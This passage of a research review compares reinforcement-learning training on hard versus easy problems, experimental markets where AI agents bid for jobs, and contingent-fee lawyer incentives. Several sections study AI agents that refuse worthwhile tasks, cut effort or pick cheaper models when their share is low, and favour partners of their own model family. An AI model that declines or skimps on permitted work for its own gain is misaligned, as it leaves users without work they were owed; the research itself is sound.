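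Some of the loss may be due to dilution, since only a fifth of the problems in the largest mixture were hard. An experiment with just two problems suggests what else contributed. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem, it usually earned no reward until it succeeded by chance, and then it improved quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made the model learn the hard one much more slowly, while a closely related easy problem slowed it less. The model improved early on the easy problem in every version. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) had earlier described how systems that generate their own training data can get stuck learning one thing at a time.

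This result is not necessarily a failure. Adding easy problems raised the AIME score from 49.6% to 61.9%, probably because those problems were closer in difficulty to the competition's. A developer who wants a good score on a standard test therefore has a sensible reason to add them, even though the model then neglects the hardest problems.

### Training on easy and hard problems separately

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found only a little evidence that training on hard problems alone helps, as it should if easy problems get in the way. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training with an automatic verifier.) The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems and discarded those it still never solved. They grouped the rest by the trained model's success rate, then trained a separate copy of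 the original model on each group.

The copies trained on easier problems improved substantially on those problems, while the copies trained on harder ones barely improved. Part of this difference comes from the method, which classed problems as "hard" if a previous training run had done badly on them. Qu and colleagues got a much larger gain from hard problems, but they used a more capable model and let it write 16,384 tokens per attempt in training, compared with 3,072 here. Some problems may be learnable only with a higher token limit.

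The researchers also measured pass@128 on three other sets of problems, as a test of how much the model could solve with many tries:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hard problems expand what a model can do. The table is weak evidence for that. Of the three changes from hard-only training, two are gains of about a point or less and one is a loss, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. There is better evidence that hard-only training does less harm than training on everything. A second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, dropped from 61.0% to 50.4% on OlympiadBench after training on everything, but only to 57.8% after training on hard problems.

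As training on hard problems continued from 512 to 2,048 steps, the Qwen model solved more of the problems that the original model had failed to solve, but overall pass@128 fell because it was forgetting how to solve easier ones. An average over both kinds of problem can therefore hide progress on the hard ones.

The paper attributes models' failure to learn some problems not only to a lack of successful attempts but also to primacy bias, a tendency to keep relying on what a model learned first. Its evidence is that reinforcement learning changes a model's internal representations very little. For four models trained this way, a linear approximation around the starting parameters closely predicted the final model's behaviour. The approximation failed badly for two models trained to copy worked examples instead. If a hard problem requires representations that the original model lacks, small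 adjustments may not produce them, even when some attempts succeed.

Researchers used a toy experiment with images to control what the model learned first. They trained a network on a collection of images in which some classes were rare, then switched to GRPO with a reward of 1 for naming the class correctly. The more uneven the initial collection was, the longer the network took to learn the rare classes. This is consistent with primacy bias, though classifying images is very different from solving mathematics problems.

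### Easier reasoning within a problem

Training can also favour some solutions to a problem over others. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) study this in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, using a mathematical model in which each reasoning step leads to one of several possible next steps. They call a chain of reasoning easy if the language model is already likely to take every step in it, and hard if at least one step is improbable.

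One example is deciding whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11. A model can compare the digits from left to right or calculate the difference, and both methods give the right answer. To compare 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0, however, the model has to calculate.

In Bu and colleagues' model, likely chains are also correct for more of the questions in a task. Where an easy chain and a hard chain diverge, the easy step therefore has the larger expected advantage. The language model also takes that step more often, and for both reasons training reinforces it more. Bu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, enough training can push the probability of any hard chain arbitrarily close to zero. The trained model then almost never solves questions that require a hard chain, even if the original model sometimes did.

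The outcome reward contributes because it gives both methods the same score whenever both work. GRPO also has no term that rewards keeping a method that is rarely needed now but may be useful later.

Bu and colleagues show that skipping easy questions or adding a KL penalty helps preserve the rare chains, though a strong penalty also slows useful learning. Their proof assumes exact gradients and a system far simpler than a real language model, and they caution against applying it directly to large models. Still, it may explain the drops in pass@128 that Nguyen and colleagues observed.

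### Moving the weight towards harder problems

The most direct remedy is to change the weight *p*(1 − *p*). Decugis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested the family

*p*(1 − *p*)^*α*,

which has its peak at a success rate of 1/(1 + *α*). Ordinary GRPO without the division has *α* = 1 and a peak at 50%. Setting *α* to 2 moves the peak to 33%, and setting it to 3 moves it to 25%. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems.

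Training worked best when it concentrated on problems with success rates between 30% and 50%. Setting *α* = 2 raised the smaller model's pass@k by 5% compared with GRPO, while *α* = 1 suited the larger model. Harder problems gave more informative updates, but the updates were noisier and fewer groups were useful. As the model improved, it had fewer hard problems left to learn from, so a fixed focus on them became wasteful.

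FADE therefore starts with a high *α* and lowers it as the average success rate rises. *α* is 3 at an average of 30%, 1.5 at 50%, and 1 from 60% upwards. FADE also adjusts how strongly training pushes against failed attempts. It reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting for the smaller model and 2,000 steps earlier for the larger one. But it does little for the hardest problems. Even with *α* = 3, a problem with a 2% success rate gets 18% of the maximum weight, and a problem that the model never solves gets none.

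Zhou and colleagues took a different approach and deliberately gave the hardest questions less weight. After tracking GRPO on a small mathematics model, they found that easy questions soon stopped producing useful updates while hard ones improved slowly. Their method, CoDaPO, multiplies each update by

*c*(1 − 4(*d* − ½)²),

where *c* measures the model's confidence in its attempts and *d* is the share that failed. The second factor is 1 when half the attempts fail and 0 when all or none do. CoDaPO then spends half its computing budget on more attempts at the highest-scoring questions.

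This raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 39.1% to 41.3%. Training only on the hardest level of the same collection gave 38.0%, and working through the levels from easy to hard gave 39.3%. On AIME 2025, CoDaPO also had a higher pass@128 than GRPO, 53.3% against 46.7%, but that is a difference of two problems out of 30. For a fixed budget, ignoring the hardest questions can be a good way to raise the average, but it will not help a developer who wants to solve those questions.

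### Rewarding one success among several attempts

Pass@k training gives credit when at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

and a small rise in *p* raises it by *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) times as much. For *k* = 8, this multiplier is about 6.9 when *p* is 2% and 0.06 when *p* is 50%. Including the usual weight of *p*(1 − *p*), the 2% problem now has about nine times the influence of the 50% problem, whereas under ordinary training it has about a thirteenth. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that several pass@k methods amount to this kind of reweighting of the ordinary advantages.

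The simplest version, from *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025), divides the attempts into sets of *k* and gives every attempt in a set credit if any of them succeeds. This lets the model try unusual approaches without losing credit for each failure, but it needs many more attempts. Reusing attempts in several sets gave similar pass@k results with a quarter of the attempts, and an exact formula for the advantages removed the random variation from choosing the sets. Chen and colleagues report that pass@k rose without lowering pass@1.

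Other results show that training for pass@k can lower pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, trained Google's Gemma 2 model on mathematics problems with different values of *k*. Raising *k* from 1 to 8 increased pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% and lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, gaining five points on pass@16 and losing two and a half on pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a single update can raise pass@k and lower pass@1. Users who see only one answer would notice the drop in pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis suggest changing *k* during training and report that this can improve both measures.

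They also report that pass@k training restarted learning on difficult problems where ordinary training had stalled. Qu and colleagues found the opposite on their hard set, where larger values of *k* made both pass@k and pass@1 worse. The results probably differ because the starting success rates did. Pass@k training can give more weight to a rare success, but if all eight attempts fail, it has no success to reinforce. It also gives failures some of the credit. In Walder and Karkhanis's basic formula, with one success in eight attempts and *k* = 4, each failure gets 43% as much credit as the success. This encourages variety, but it also narrows the difference in credit between a rare correct solution and the failures.

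### Helping the model to succeed once

When a model never solves a problem, its developers can sample more attempts to try to get a first success. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 15% for a group of eight, but it takes eight times as much compute to produce. At a success rate of 0.1%, even a group of 64 contains a success only about 6% of the time.

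Qu and colleagues tried two simpler ways of getting the model to explore. One added an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of the next token unpredictable. The other loosened the limit on how far a single update can raise a token's probability, so that rare successes would count for more. Both made the model's output increasingly random without making many more problems solvable.

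Hints worked. The researchers' method, also called POPE, shows the model the opening of a human-written solution and tells it to continue from there. They tried a few lengths and chose the shortest opening that led to at least one success. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without hints, and tested it without hints. Pass@1 on the hard set rose to 15.5%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary training on the same problems. In the mixture with 1,000 easy problems, hints raised pass@1 from 2.2% to 14.0%. The second comparison slightly overstates the benefit of hints, because the hinted copies also increased the share of hard problems, but the gap is large.

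Another test supports the idea that the model learned something it could use without hints. When the researchers told it to continue from the hint without repeating any of it, the model solved more problems with hints but did worse without them. Repeating the opening steps seems to have helped it reach similar points by itself.

POPE's main limitation is that it needs existing solutions. Most mathematics collections include them, but a novel research problem or a long software task may not have one. Directly imitating the solutions also worked poorly, as training the model to copy them in full left its pass@1 on the hard set at 2.0%. Qu and colleagues expect that hints may also fail when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires.

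### Missing signals and refused cases

A model trained with GRPO learns little from a problem it has a 2% chance of solving, much as a lawyer may turn down a claim with a 2% chance of winning. Users who need help with difficult problems lose out as a result, as do clients with difficult claims.

The lawyer turns down the case because it is expected to cost more than it pays. The model does attempt the hard problem, eight times, just as it does an easy one, but it learns nothing because all eight attempts get the same reward. This can happen even if the model doesn't estimate its chances, care about its reward or prefer easy work.

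Doubling the value of a claim may make it worth accepting, but doubling the reward for solving a hard problem has no effect when all eight attempts in a group fail, because none of them earns the reward. In versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, doubling the reward also has no effect on groups that contain both successes and failures, because the division cancels the change. Extra attempts or a hint can help where a larger reward can't, because they can produce the success that the algorithm needs.

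GRPO also differs from a lawyer in how it treats near-certain successes. A claim with a 98% chance of winning is an excellent case for a lawyer if it is large enough, and among claims of equal value and cost, a lawyer would take the one most likely to win. GRPO favours problems of middling difficulty. It gives a problem with a 98% success rate the same small weight as one with a 2% rate, because the model has little left to learn from a problem it almost always solves.

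Rewarding only success contributes to the lack of a training signal when every attempt in a group fails. An attempt that solves nine tenths of a problem and then makes a mistake earns the same 0 as nonsense. A process reward requires the extra work of judging each step, but it could distinguish better failures from worse ones, so the model could still learn from that group.

Developers do make decisions that resemble screening. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) keeps only the groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. CoDaPO directs extra attempts to the problems expected to produce the most learning. Unlike the model, developers pay for computing time, so they have reason to use it where it will produce the largest improvement. Lawyers reason similarly about their hours, but here the developer's software chooses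 the problems, unlike in experiments where agents pick their own jobs.

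## AI agents choosing jobs in experimental markets

An AI agent that can refuse work could, like a contingent-fee lawyer, accept only the jobs that will probably pay. Models in training rarely have that choice, so researchers have built artificial markets in which agents bid for jobs and keep what they earn. In two such markets from 2026, agents responded to prices and competition. However, partly because of how the markets pay, neither gives clear evidence that agents avoid hard work.

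### A market that pays more for hard tasks

*When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes Diagon, a market of 25 agents that hire one another. The agents run on five inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano. Each agent starts with $1 and has extra tools for one of five fields, such as coding or data science. The market's 234 tasks come from three existing benchmarks and include professional assignments, data queries and calls to software functions.

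In each round, every agent receives two tasks and must offer both to the others. Agents browse the listings and submit a sealed bid for each job they want, with a price and a short proposal. The agent offering the job picks a winner, and the winner chooses which of three Claude models does the work and how much reasoning it uses. The winner pays for that computation from its own balance, so it can lose money on a job.

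The posted reward for a task is

*R* = 5*C*/*p*,

where *C* is what the task costs when Claude Sonnet 4.6 does it and *p* is the task's past pass rate. Each contract counts as a bundle of ten tasks, which multiplies both the reward and the cost of the work by ten.

Dividing by the pass rate *p* removes the usual reason to prefer easy work. Suppose two tasks each cost 4 cents, and one has a pass rate of 80% and the other 20%. A bundle of ten costs 40 cents in either case, but the reward is $2.50 for the easier bundle and $10 for the harder one. If contractors earned the posted reward for success and nothing for failure, both bundles would bring in $2 on average.

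In Diagon, however, even contractors that fail receive at least half of their winning bid, and the agent that offered the job decides the exact share. If success earns the full bid and failure earns half, the easy bundle brings in $2.25 on average and the hard one $6, so a contractor that could win either at the posted price would do much better with the hard one. In practice, contractors received an average of 98% of their bid for work that passed completely and 59% for work that failed completely, a difference of about 40% of the bid.

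Liu and colleagues do not break down the jobs that agents took by difficulty, which would be the most direct evidence of cherry-picking. The market also makes refusals hard to see, because the reward for a job rises by 15% each time no agent takes it, doubling after five failures. Contractors earned the lowest profit per contract on coding jobs and the highest on data queries and web and media jobs. If agents had only chased profit, competition should have narrowed that gap, although their specialised tools may have kept them from switching fields.

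Agents were more visibly selective about trading partners. When they could see another agent's model family, the share of trades between different families fell from 86% to 67%.

After 24 rounds, the average agent in the market had $166, compared with $50.50 in a version where agents did their own tasks. Some of this difference comes from the accounting rather than better work. Under Liu and colleagues' formulas, an agent that hires a contractor collects the full posted reward even if the work fails, while an agent that does its own task earns in proportion to its score. Tasks did succeed somewhat more often in the market (59% compared with 50%).

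Contract size mattered because choosing a job also costs money. Agents spend tokens reading listings, writing bids and judging results, and Diagon charges for those tokens at the ordinary rate even when it multiplies the cost of the work by ten. When Liu and colleagues stopped bundling work into larger contracts, agents went bankrupt. The reward was still the same multiple of the cost of the work, but it no longer covered the cost of choosing jobs. Each variation of the market ran only once, though this result follows fairly directly from the arithmetic. Law firms have the same difficulty with small claims, since they have to assess a claim before they know whether it is worth bringing.

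### Competing on a freelance platform

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance platform called AI-Work. The main comparison lasts 100 rounds, with 16 jobs per round spread across four skills. In each round, an agent either bids on up to five jobs or trains a skill, which earns no money but improves its later work. An agent can win up to three jobs at once. Everyone can see agents' reputations, but no agent can see anyone's true skill, including its own.

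The platform ranks bids by

*r*^0.6 × (*B*/*b*)^0.4,

where *r* is the agent's reputation for that skill, *B* is the client's budget and *b* is the bid, and then adds a little random noise. Bidding 55% of the budget instead of 90% raises the score by about 22%. An agent would need a reputation 39% higher to get the same improvement without lowering its price.

The agents in the main experiments do no real work. The simulation generates the quality of each job from the winning agent's hidden skill. Poor work damages the winner's reputation, but it still receives its full bid. The work also costs the agent nothing, so its whole fee is profit, even when it bids low.

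Chiu and colleagues compared eight language models with two agents that followed fixed rules. The Specialist worked through skills and jobs in a set order and bid 90% of each job's budget. The Greedy agent bid on the jobs with the largest budgets, offering 80%. Both spent some rounds training, regardless of market conditions.

In the table, market share is the agent's share of all earnings, and win rate is the percentage of its bids that won a job. Specialisation runs from 0, for an agent that spreads itself evenly across skills, to 1, for one that concentrates on a single skill. The last column is the average budget of the job the agent ranked first.

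| Agent | Market share | Win rate | Specialisation | First-choice budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 92.6% | 0.39 | $8.20 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 58.9% | 0.73 | $8.40 |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | 55.8% | 0.56 | $8.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 47.1% | 0.63 | $8.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 52.6% | 0.27 | $8.30 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9% | 44.6% | 0.49 | $7.00 |
| Kimi K2 | 9.6% | 50.4% | 0.53 | $8.10 |
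| Specialist | 7.1% | 33.7% | 0.60 | $9.50 |
| Greedy | 5.2% | 21.9% | 0.10 | $10.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 18.6% | 0.66 | $9.50 |

The seven models that beat both fixed rules all targeted lower-paid jobs than the Greedy agent did, which makes sense when the best-paid jobs attract the strongest competition. GPT-OSS-120B cut prices the most and won nearly all its bids, at an average of 55% of the budget. Specialising didn't reliably help, since Llama 4 Maverick was more specialised than GPT-OSS-120B and did far worse. The order of the leading models is uncertain because the results come from ten runs, and the 95% interval for GPT-5's market share spans about 8% to 20%.

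Unlike a lawyer, who turns down cases that will probably fail, an agent in AI-Work avoids jobs that it probably won't be given. Once it has a job, its immediate pay doesn't depend on whether the work succeeds.

Another version of the market multiplies the winner's payment by the quality of its work, which makes it more like a contingent fee. Chiu and colleagues tested this under ten variations of the market's rules, and a measure of clients' benefit rose in all ten, from an average of 0.31 to 0.66. Training in the final rounds increased in only four, so most of the gain probably came from something else, perhaps from clients paying less for poor work.

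### How much effort a share buys

Neither market isolates the effect of an agent's share on how hard it works. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* does this with a formula for the quality of a language model's output:

*q* = *M*(1 − *e*^(−*kx*)).

Here *x* is the number of tokens the model uses, *M* is the best quality it can reach and *k* determines how quickly it gets there. Each extra token helps less than the one before. If full quality is worth *v* to the principal, the agent receives a share *a* of the value and each token costs *c*, the agent's profit is

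*avM*(1 − *e*^(−*kx*)) − *cx*.

One more token adds *avMk* *e*^(−*kx*) to the agent's payment and costs *c*. The first token is the most useful, and it adds *avMk*. If that is no more than *c*, the agent does nothing. Otherwise it continues until the next token would add exactly what it costs, which happens at

*x* = ln(*avMk*/*c*)/*k*.

Substituting this into the formula for quality gives

*q* = *M*(1 − *c*/(*avMk*)).

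Suppose *vMk*/*c* is 20, so that the first token is worth 20 times its price to the two parties together. The agent starts work only if its share exceeds 5%. An agent with a one-third share produces 85% of the attainable quality, compared with 95% for an agent that owns the whole result. The agent with a third uses only 63% as many tokens as the full owner, but the tokens it leaves out are the least useful.

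A third is much less effective when the task is worth less relative to the cost of computation:

| *vMk*/*c* | Share at which effort starts | Quality with a one-third share | Quality with full ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 85% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

In the last row, the task is worth doing, but an agent that receives a third of the value refuses it. The same formula predicts both early stopping and refusal, depending on how much is at stake. It applies Danzon's rule for lawyers' hours to tokens and, like that rule, predicts more effort on larger cases.

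A principal may earn more by accepting lower quality. If it keeps whatever the agent doesn't receive, it earns the most by offering a share equal to the square root of the share at which the agent starts to make an effort. When the agent starts at 5%, the best share is about 22%, which yields 78% of the attainable quality. Paying a third would improve the work but leave the principal with less.

The agent may also save money by using a weaker model. On a set of mathematics problems, the smaller of two Llama models levelled off at 50% accuracy and the larger at 82%. The researchers priced the larger model at four times as much per token. In theory, an agent should switch to the larger model only when its share exceeds 37%, so an agent with a one-third share would use the smaller one. A simple learning algorithm that had to find the switching point by trial and error switched at about 41%.

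### Promising a model money

All these calculations assume that the agent cares about its profit. Economists often test whether people care about profit by paying them for tedious tasks, such as adding numbers or counting zeros in a table. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave eight such tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 20 attempts per model at each task. One version of the instructions promised $0.50 per correct answer, and another said there would be no payment.

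Average accuracy was 68.6% with the promise and 68.1% without it. Accuracy was also 68.6% when the models were told to act as human participants, whether or not those instructions offered money. Each version produced 3,680 answers, so an improvement of more than about three percentage points would probably have been visible. Some models did better on particular tasks when promised money, but often did worse on others. Su's experiment with personal-assistant tasks also found no effect from incentive wording.

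Reasoning models can write more or fewer tokens before answering, and *Contracting for LLM Delegation* treats this as effort. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they explain the result by arguing that a model has no effort to adjust because its architecture fixes how much computation each query triggers. The experiment set adjustable models to high reasoning effort and compared accuracy, so it left little room for a promise of money to increase effort.

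The tasks may also have left little room for improvement. The models solved every addition problem and at least 90% of the problems in three other tasks. They did poorly at counting zeros and copying strings of symbols. Belotti and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses in counting and exact copying that trying harder might not fix.

Models respond to payments when a prompt tells them to maximise profit and gives them a way to do it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* tested three larger language models in place of the learning algorithm. Each model saw the two Llama models' prices, its current share and the results of its last 20 decisions, then chose a Llama model and a token limit. All three chose the more expensive Llama model more often as their share rose. But they set lower token limits than the theory recommends, and two of them often chose the expensive model when the cheap one would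 have been more profitable.

The two experiments test different things. Belotti and colleagues mentioned money but asked for a correct answer, which the models were already trying to give. The other experiment made profit the task, so agents that chose a cheaper model when the share was low were following instructions.

### People choosing between simple and complex tasks

People paid mainly for success sometimes choose the harder task. In *Choosing Complexity*, Gill and Qiao (2026) had 307 students follow rules for typing a sequence of 20 letters within 60 seconds. Each student chose twice between a simpler and a more complex rule. In one choice, success paid $6.50 for the simpler rule and $11 for the more complex one. In the other, it paid $5 and $9. Failure always paid $1.

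Students chose the more complex rule 51% of the time. Those who did better on a reasoning test chose it more often, which makes sense if they were more likely to succeed. Among equally able students, those who overestimated their test score also chose it more often. Overestimating the score by two points, rather than underestimating it by two, was associated with a 21-percentage-point higher chance of choosing the complex rule.

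Gill and Qiao estimate that about 75% of the choices maximised the student's expected payment, and that in every mistake the student chose a rule that was too complex, which is the opposite of cherry-picking. Students who failed lost little beyond the payment they missed, and the higher reward for the complex rule tempted even those who would probably fail.

The estimate depends on a statistical model, because each student attempted only the rule they had chosen from each pair. In earlier sessions where students had no choice, 76% succeeded at the simpler rule in the higher-paying pair and 43% at the more complex one. At those rates, the simpler rule pays $5.16 on average and the complex one $5.32. The two were almost equally good for an average student, so it is hard to tell exactly who chose wrongly. The finding that overconfident students chose harder rules is more reliable, since it doesn't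 require estimating how they would have done on the other rule.

Letting students choose also changed the success rates. For the same pair, 53% succeeded at the simpler rule and 56% at the more complex one, so the large difference in difficulty seemed to disappear. Stronger students had moved to the complex rule, leaving weaker ones with the simple rule. Success rates for AI agents that choose their own jobs can mislead in the same way. An agent in AI-Work could raise its win rate without improving by bidding only on jobs no other agent wanted.

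The students and the Diagon agents were both offered higher prices for harder tasks, whereas a lawyer's percentage hardly varies with the difficulty of the case. Whether an agent paid for success tends to choose easy or hard work may therefore depend on how much more the hard work pays. Gill and Qiao's results suggest that overconfidence pushes it towards hard work.

### Rules, prompts and training

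An agent may be selective because someone wrote a rule, because a prompt told it to be, or because training made it so. The Greedy agent in AI-Work pursued the highest-paid jobs only because a programmer had written that rule. Diagon's rules also shape behaviour from outside the agents. Every six rounds, the market deactivates the poorest agent and copies the richest, which changes which agents are present without retraining any of the models. Stronger selection, in which three agents were deactivated every three rounds, worsened every outcome that Liu and colleagues tested.

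Chiu and colleagues tested the effect of prompts by giving the same model, GPT-5, different instructions. In one prompt, they told the model to assess its own skills, study its rivals and plan ahead, and included a question about "underserved niches with less competition". Agents with this prompt averaged a market share of 14.3%, compared with 9.7% for agents told simply to reason step by step. The first-choice jobs of agents with the fuller prompt also had slightly smaller budgets, $7.70 compared with $8.10. In a separate set of markets, agents given a version with the same three headings (skills, rivals and planning) but without most of the market advice did better than those with the step-by-step prompt and worse than those with the full one. The advantage therefore came partly from organising the model's reasoning and partly from telling it what to look for.

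Even the agents with the strategic prompt responded only moderately to a large change in pay. In a small market with two skills, Chiu and colleagues swapped the budgets at round 30, so that jobs for one skill rose from about $1 to about $10 and jobs for the other fell from about $10 to about $1. The strategic agents increased the share of their bidding on the skill that now paid more by 12.5 percentage points, and agents with a simpler prompt increased it by 3.6 points. The strategic agents then moved back towards their old speciality when established rivals outcompeted them.

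There is much less evidence about the effects of training. The eight models in AI-Work received the same instructions and still behaved differently, so something about the models themselves must matter. But they differ in size, architecture and training text as well as in any reinforcement learning, and the experiment can't show which of these made GPT-OSS-120B cut its prices. The learning algorithm in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* learned to economise from reward alone, but it isn't a language model, and its reward subtracted the cost of every token, unlike a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

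A direct test would compare one model before and after training with outcome rewards, giving both versions the same prompt and list of jobs. The jobs would need known pass rates and a flat payment for success, so that prices didn't cancel out the advantage of easy work as they do in Diagon. If the later version turned down more hard jobs at the same level of skill, training would be the likely cause.

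## How contingent-fee lawyers work and settle

After accepting a case, a contingent-fee lawyer must decide how long to keep working on it. *The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort* (Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues, 1985) gives the example of a lawyer who can settle a claim for $6,000 after 20 hours. At a one-third fee, the lawyer earns $2,000, or $100 an hour. A trial might double the recovery to $12,000 but take another 40 hours. The lawyer would then earn $4,000 for 60 hours, or about $67 an hour.

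The average understates the incentive to settle. A trial takes 40 more hours and brings the lawyer only $2,000 more, or $50 an hour, so a lawyer who could earn $80 an hour on other cases would earn more by settling. The client would get $8,000 from a trial instead of $4,000 from a settlement. Together, lawyer and client would gain $6,000, or $150 per extra hour, so a lawyer who kept the whole recovery would go to trial. The example leaves out the risk of losing, which gives the client a reason to settle too.

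Economists disagree about whether contingent-fee lawyers stop early. Danzon concludes that if lawyer and client care only about the average outcome, a lawyer on a contingent fee does as much work as a fully informed client paying by the hour would choose. The prediction that lawyers stop early applies when the client can't check the hours.

### Hours on small and large cases

Kritzer and colleagues interviewed 371 lawyers who had worked for hourly fees and 267 who had worked for contingent fees, in cases picked at random from those that ended in 1978 in 12 state and federal courts. Because the two groups handled different kinds of cases, the researchers built a statistical model to estimate how long each type of lawyer would spend on the same case. The model had 30 variables, including the amount at stake, the complexity of the case and the number of documents the other side filed.

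| Case | Hourly lawyer | Contingent-fee lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly case | 50.6 hours | 42.1 hours |
| Average contingent-fee case | 47.9 hours | 50.7 hours |
| Average of all cases | 49.5 hours | 45.7 hours |

The difference was clearest in small cases. On a $6,000 case, contingent-fee lawyers spent about 7 fewer hours than hourly lawyers, or 22% less time. The median case in state courts involved about $4,500, so a gap at this level could affect more than half of all lawsuits for money. For larger cases, Kritzer and colleagues found no significant gap, and contingent-fee lawyers may have worked longer. But those estimates were less precise, so the study could have missed a real difference.

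Different factors also seemed to influence how long each group worked. Contingent-fee lawyers' hours rose faster with the amount at stake than hourly lawyers' did. Hourly lawyers who tended to spend extra time polishing documents worked longer than other hourly lawyers, but this tendency made no detectable difference among contingent-fee lawyers.

Some of these differences may have nothing to do with fees. Contingent-fee lawyers nearly always represent plaintiffs, but 71% of the hourly lawyers in the study represented defendants. The researchers looked separately at hourly lawyers who represented plaintiffs and found that this group fell between contingent-fee lawyers and hourly defense lawyers. Each brief filed by the other side was associated with about eight extra hours of work for defendants' lawyers and about four for plaintiffs' lawyers, whether they charged by the hour or a contingent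 fee. Lawyers' sensitivity to the amount at stake, however, did seem to depend on the fee.

Even if the fee caused the whole 7-hour gap, clients may not have been worse off. Hourly lawyers have a reason to work too long, so the contingent-fee lawyers' hours may have been closer to the right amount. In a separate analysis, the same researchers found no relationship between the hours contingent-fee lawyers worked and the results they got. This is only weak evidence that extra hours are useless, because lawyers may work longest on cases that are going badly.

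### Why lawyer and client value a settlement differently

In *Contingency Fee Conflicts*, Calandrillo, Deliganis and Brocato argue that contingent fees lead lawyers to settle cases that their clients should take to trial. In their main example, the lawyer receives one third of any recovery, the claim has a 60% chance of winning $100,000, and a trial would cost the lawyer $15,000. The lawyer's expected gain from a trial is a $20,000 fee minus the $15,000 cost, or $5,000. A $15,000 settlement pays the lawyer the same, so the lawyer does better by settling for any amount above that than by going to trial. The client, who keeps two thirds, expects $40,000 from a trial and should refuse any offer below $60,000.

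In general, if the lawyer's share is *a*, the chance of winning is *p*, the award is *A* and the trial costs the lawyer *c*, the lawyer's lowest acceptable settlement is

*pA* − *c*/*a*,

while the client's is *pA*. The smaller the lawyer's share, the wider the gap. Every dollar of trial costs lowers the lawyer's minimum by three dollars when the fee is one third.

The client's $60,000 minimum is a questionable standard, however, because it ignores the lawyer's $15,000 trial cost. Someone who owned the whole claim and paid for the trial would accept $45,000. An offer of $50,000 is therefore worse than a trial for the client, but better for the lawyer and client together. Kritzer and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier research, arguing that a client who pays nothing for extra hours will always want more of them. Real clients may also need the money soon or fear ending up with nothing,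 and either would lower the amount they should accept.

### How contingent fees could lead to too few settlements

Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2002) argue in *A Note on Settlements under the Contingent Fee Method of Compensating Lawyers* that contingent fees could produce too few settlements. The standard argument that they produce too many treats the cost of a trial as fixed. But the lawyer decides how much work to put into a trial, and a lawyer who receives only a share of the award will put in too little. Because a trial with little preparation costs the lawyer less, the lawyer has less reason to avoid it and can hold out for a higher settlement, which more defendants refuse.

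Suppose both sides of the $100,000 claim agree that the award at trial would average $60,000 if the plaintiff's side spends $15,000 on the trial, but only $36,000 if it spends $2,000. A trial would cost the defendant $20,000, so the defendant will pay up to that much more than the expected award to settle. The first row of the table describes a client who pays for the trial and keeps the whole award.

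| Who pays for the trial | Plaintiff's side accepts at least | Defendant pays at most | Room for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client, $15,000 | $45,000 | $80,000 | $35,000 |
| Contingent-fee lawyer, $15,000 | $15,000 | $80,000 | $65,000 |
| Contingent-fee lawyer, $2,000 | $30,000 | $56,000 | $26,000 |

If the lawyer would prepare fully, a contingent fee nearly doubles the room for agreement, as the standard argument predicts. But a lawyer with a one-third share would rather spend $2,000, because the expected profit is then $10,000 instead of $5,000. At that level of spending, there is less room for agreement than when the client paid for the trial. Since the two sides usually disagree about what a case is worth, less room means fewer settlements. The example covers only how often cases settle, but Polinsky and Rubinfeld conclude that the lawyer's settlement demand can also be too high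 for the client's good.

The reversal requires a large drop in preparation. In this example, the lawyer has to spend under $5,000, less than a third of what the paying client would. Kritzer and colleagues found a gap of only 22% in small cases, although they measured all the hours on a case and only 12% of their cases went to trial. Polinsky and Rubinfeld's argument therefore shows that theory alone can't establish that contingent fees cause too many settlements, but not that they usually cause too few.

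A lawyer's reluctance to go to trial may help the client. In *Contingent Fees, Signaling and Settlement Authority*, Leshem models a plaintiff who knows how strong the claim is and a defendant who doesn't. The defendant has to refuse some high demands, because otherwise every plaintiff would make one. A lawyer on a contingent fee has more to lose from a trial, so a smaller risk of refusal is enough to discourage exaggeration. The defendant can then accept honest demands more often, and the client is more likely to settle for the same amount.

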